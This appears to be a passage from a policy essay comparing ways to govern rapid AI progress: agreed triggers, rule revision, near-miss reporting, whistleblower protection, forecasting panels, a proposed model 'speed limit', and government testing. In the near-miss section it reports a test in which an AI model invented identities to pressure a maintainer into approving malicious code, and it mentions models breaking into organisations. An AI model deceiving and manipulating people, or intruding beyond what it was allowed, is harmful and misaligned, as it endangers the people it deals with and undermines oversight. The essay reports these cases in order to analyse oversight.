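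Triggers can also change behaviour. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, the markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. An AI developer approaching a trigger might similarly hurry to finish a training run.

Unlike a share index, Anthropic's threshold of a twofold, AI-driven speed-up is open to argument. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company has already crossed it. In its stock-market filing, published the same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic interprets the measurement and would also bear the consequences of crossing the threshold, so it is the party most likely to bend the trigger to its own interests. An agreement that an outsider takes the measurement, and that a result too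 close to call counts as a crossing, would remove much of that temptation.

### Rules that schedule their own revision

A regulator that has set a trigger using an old growth rate needs a way to correct the trigger. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) found only a handful of American environmental, health and safety programmes that both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge.

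Air-pollution regulation shows how planned revision can work. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years. In 1997 the agency set its first limits for very fine particles, and industry disputed the science. Congress paid for years of further research, and an independent team reanalysed the most important studies and largely confirmed their findings. The EPA tightened one of the limits in 2006.

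The EPA did not keep to the schedule. It completed its reviews of particle standards in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at gaps of nine, six and eight years. The 1997 review happened when it did because the American Lung Association had sued the agency for missing its deadline. A statutory deadline seems to need someone with the right to sue to enforce it.

The European Union's AI Act contains several powers of this kind. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission change the computation threshold for general-purpose models without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold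 in four years.

These powers are much better suited to correcting underestimates than misclassifications. The Commission can adjust a threshold or add a use within the areas the Act already lists, but it can't create a new category. If the 2021 proposal had become law unchanged, the Commission couldn't have used such powers to cover general-purpose models, and the EU would have needed a new act.

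Planned revision causes problems even when the revisions are sensible, because companies can't rely on rules that may soon change. Unnecessary changes also make them redo their compliance work. Regular reviews give lobbyists repeated chances to influence the rules, and a large developer can send lawyers to every review, while a charity or a small company may manage only one. If a rule expires unless somebody renews it, its opponents can end it by delaying the renewal.

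### Reporting near misses and investigating accidents

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though the scheme does not protect anyone who commits a crime or has an accident. The scheme has received about two million reports.

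The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can't make rules, so it has none of its own to defend. It can blame an airline, a manufacturer or the FAA, and courts can't use its official reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

American flying has become far safer since then, but reporting is only one possible reason. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground. Reports can also leave out the essential fact. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew in the same aircraft struggled with MCAS and saved the flight by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. They logged some of the faults but not that they had switched off the motor, and the next crew flew without knowing about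 it.

There are many AI near misses to report. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm.

Copying aviation's system would be harder, for several reasons:

- **Noticing.** Everybody knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until the company told them.
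- **Records.** Investigators recover an aircraft's flight recorders themselves. An AI developer keeps the logs on its own computers, and OpenAI did not send its incident logs when members of Congress asked.
- **Causes.** An engineer can find a cracked part. Nobody can yet reliably trace a model's decision to its origin in training.
- **Repetition.** An aircraft type flies for decades, so a lesson stays useful. Developers replace models within months, and the lessons have to be about how companies train and test them.
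- **Immunity.** Pilots report partly to protect their licences. AI researchers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal, which a regulator's promise of leniency does nothing to prevent.

California law already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic has proposed a national 15-day rule for serious security incidents. Both deal with harm or serious danger, not with the odd log entries of May and June 2026 that nobody at OpenAI followed up. A confidential scheme for reporting small anomalies, run by a body with no power to punish, would come closer to what NASA does.

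False alarms would mostly take up analysts' time, which is a minor problem until there are so many that analysts miss the important report. A company could use the scheme to serve its own interests by deciding for itself which incidents are serious, and a regulator could do so by withholding reports that showed its own tests had failed.

### Protecting people who speak up

Reporting schemes depend on employees who expect to keep their jobs. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the stock-market regulator did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost important responsibilities.

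Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and these rewards are most common in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap, but most remedies in this field have weaker evidence behind them.

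California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. It covers what they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not list outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, and the law might not have covered those conversations. Embedded evaluators will learn much less if employees are not protected when they talk to them.

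A mistaken whistleblower can damage an honest company or disclose something dangerous, such as a way around a model's safeguards. A secure channel to officials who understand the technology would limit both harms. A company can control an internal hotline because it runs it, and an employee with a grudge or a job offer from a rival can misuse an external one.

### Standing forecasting panels

Some proposals would have governments keep a permanent panel of forecasters, who would give dated probabilities for particular events and be scored on their accuracy afterwards. Ministers could plan around these probabilities, and investigators could later check what the government had believed at the time. A record of those beliefs is the evidence most often missing from disputes over whether an institution misjudged something.

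Expectations for forecasting should be modest, because even the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat a simple extension of the trend. A government could therefore start by having one analyst update the trend every month. It could use a panel for questions that have no trend, such as how a rival country would respond to a new law.

Governments have trouble using such forecasts even when they have them. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020 but never regularly included its forecasts in their reports. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security officials to find out why. The officials described rivalry between offices, decision-makers with little interest in probabilities, and colleagues who did not know what the market could do.

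A panel that raises false alarms could lead to costly rules, and after one or two false alarms officials would stop listening. Whoever writes the panel's questions has the most power over it. An agency that wanted to avoid warnings could ask whether AI will win an official prize by 2027 instead of whether it will do the work that deserves one. Panellists who hold shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest.

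### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published an outline for American legislation that combines several of these remedies. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to embed evaluators in every frontier developer. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

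The waiting period is the most original part. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company may lengthen it over time. A fixed wait has a greater effect as AI research gets faster. If each model takes 60 days to help produce its successor, a company can go through about six generations a year. A 14-day wait cuts that to five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. If AI shortened the work to ten days, the company could go through 36 generations a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

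The rule would need to define "much stronger", and a developer could avoid meeting that definition by making a series of small upgrades, much as Boeing presented the changes to the 737 one at a time. A false alarm would also do harm, because a 90-day wait over a harmless model would delay everything useful that its successors would have done, including the medical research that Amodei hopes for.

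Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". When the argument resumed in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, according to Fortune (2026).

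The effects of particular rules are easier to predict than the motives behind them. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of about $65 billion on them, while a competitor with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for audits and reports, unless the law exempts smaller developers. It is much less plausible for the waiting period, which would hurt most whichever company is furthest ahead.

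If each company picks its own evaluator, evaluators will compete to be lenient. To address this, Anthropic's proposed framework would create a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, as The Decoder reports, and would bar financial ties between the two. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding. If industry helps with both, its role will also need oversight.

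Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But any bill must survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for lighter rules.

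### Oversight that does not need the company's consent

Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress use its subpoena power to obtain the unredacted METR report from Anthropic, along with whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could also cover the computing figures that Anthropic decided not to show METR. However, committees leak, and an unfounded inquiry would tie up the people who are supposed to make the models safe. A party could also easily capture the process to embarrass a company or protect a donor.

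Securities law is a less visible check. Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so the company has a reason to be candid there that it doesn't have in a blog post. But investors care about losses to the company, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

Compulsory government testing is the most direct approach. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require the US government's AI testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. If 20 models arrive in a year and the centre can finish five in time,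 the other 15 can be released untested and still appear to have legal approval. A developer or its allies in Congress could capture this system without changing the law, by keeping the centre's budget small. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

### When more rules mean less control

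One objection to a long list of remedies is that each new rule takes up reviewers' attention. Suppose an agency has 40 technical staff, like the European Commission's AI safety unit, and reviews 20 new models a year. Each model gets 24 months of staff time. If a new law also requires a filing for every upgrade, and the agency receives 200 filings, each gets about ten weeks. The agency then reviews ten times as much but may be less likely to find problems.

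Banking offers some evidence for this. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England found that the international rules on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. The later rules let large banks calculate their own risks with elaborate models. They also found that, among about 100 big banks, a simple ratio of capital to total assets distinguished the ones that failed in the 2008 crisis better than a ratio that weighted assets by risk. Complex rules also favour large companies, which can afford specialists who understand the rules and find the gaps.

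This argument is limited because the comparison covers one crisis, and banks would have learned to exploit the crude ratio if regulators had relied on it alone. It also doesn't support having no rules, since the derivatives market that Brooksley Born wanted to examine had very few. It does suggest that an agency with 40 people should prefer a few requirements it can check in person to hundreds of documents it can only file. One such requirement would be an unannounced test of a company's halt system.

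### How the remedies compare

In the table below, "moderate" means that comparisons or a long record in another field support the remedy, though other explanations remain. "Weak" means the support comes mainly from single cases and reasoning. No remedy has strong evidence from AI.

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Incentives to understate; tests that miss a jump | Weak: METR found things the public could not see, but bank examiners have missed plain warnings |
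| Triggers agreed in advance | Habituation; delay | Weak for AI, moderate for markets, where the measure is beyond dispute |
| Scheduled revision of rules | Delay; outdated forecasts | Weak: few programmes, and the EPA's reviews ran years late |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Habituation | Moderate in aviation, untested in AI |
| Independent accident investigation | Habituation; old categories | Moderate in aviation, but AI investigators may not get the logs |
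| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Incentives; habituation | Moderate for exposing fraud, untested for AI risks |
| Standing forecasting panels | Poor forecasts | Moderate for combining forecasts, weak for changing decisions |
| Compulsory wait before a model helps build its successor | Competitive incentives; delay | Very weak: one company began a 14-day version in late 2026 |
| Subpoenas and government tests | Incentives; late information | Weak: the powers are real, but the results depend on staff and budget |
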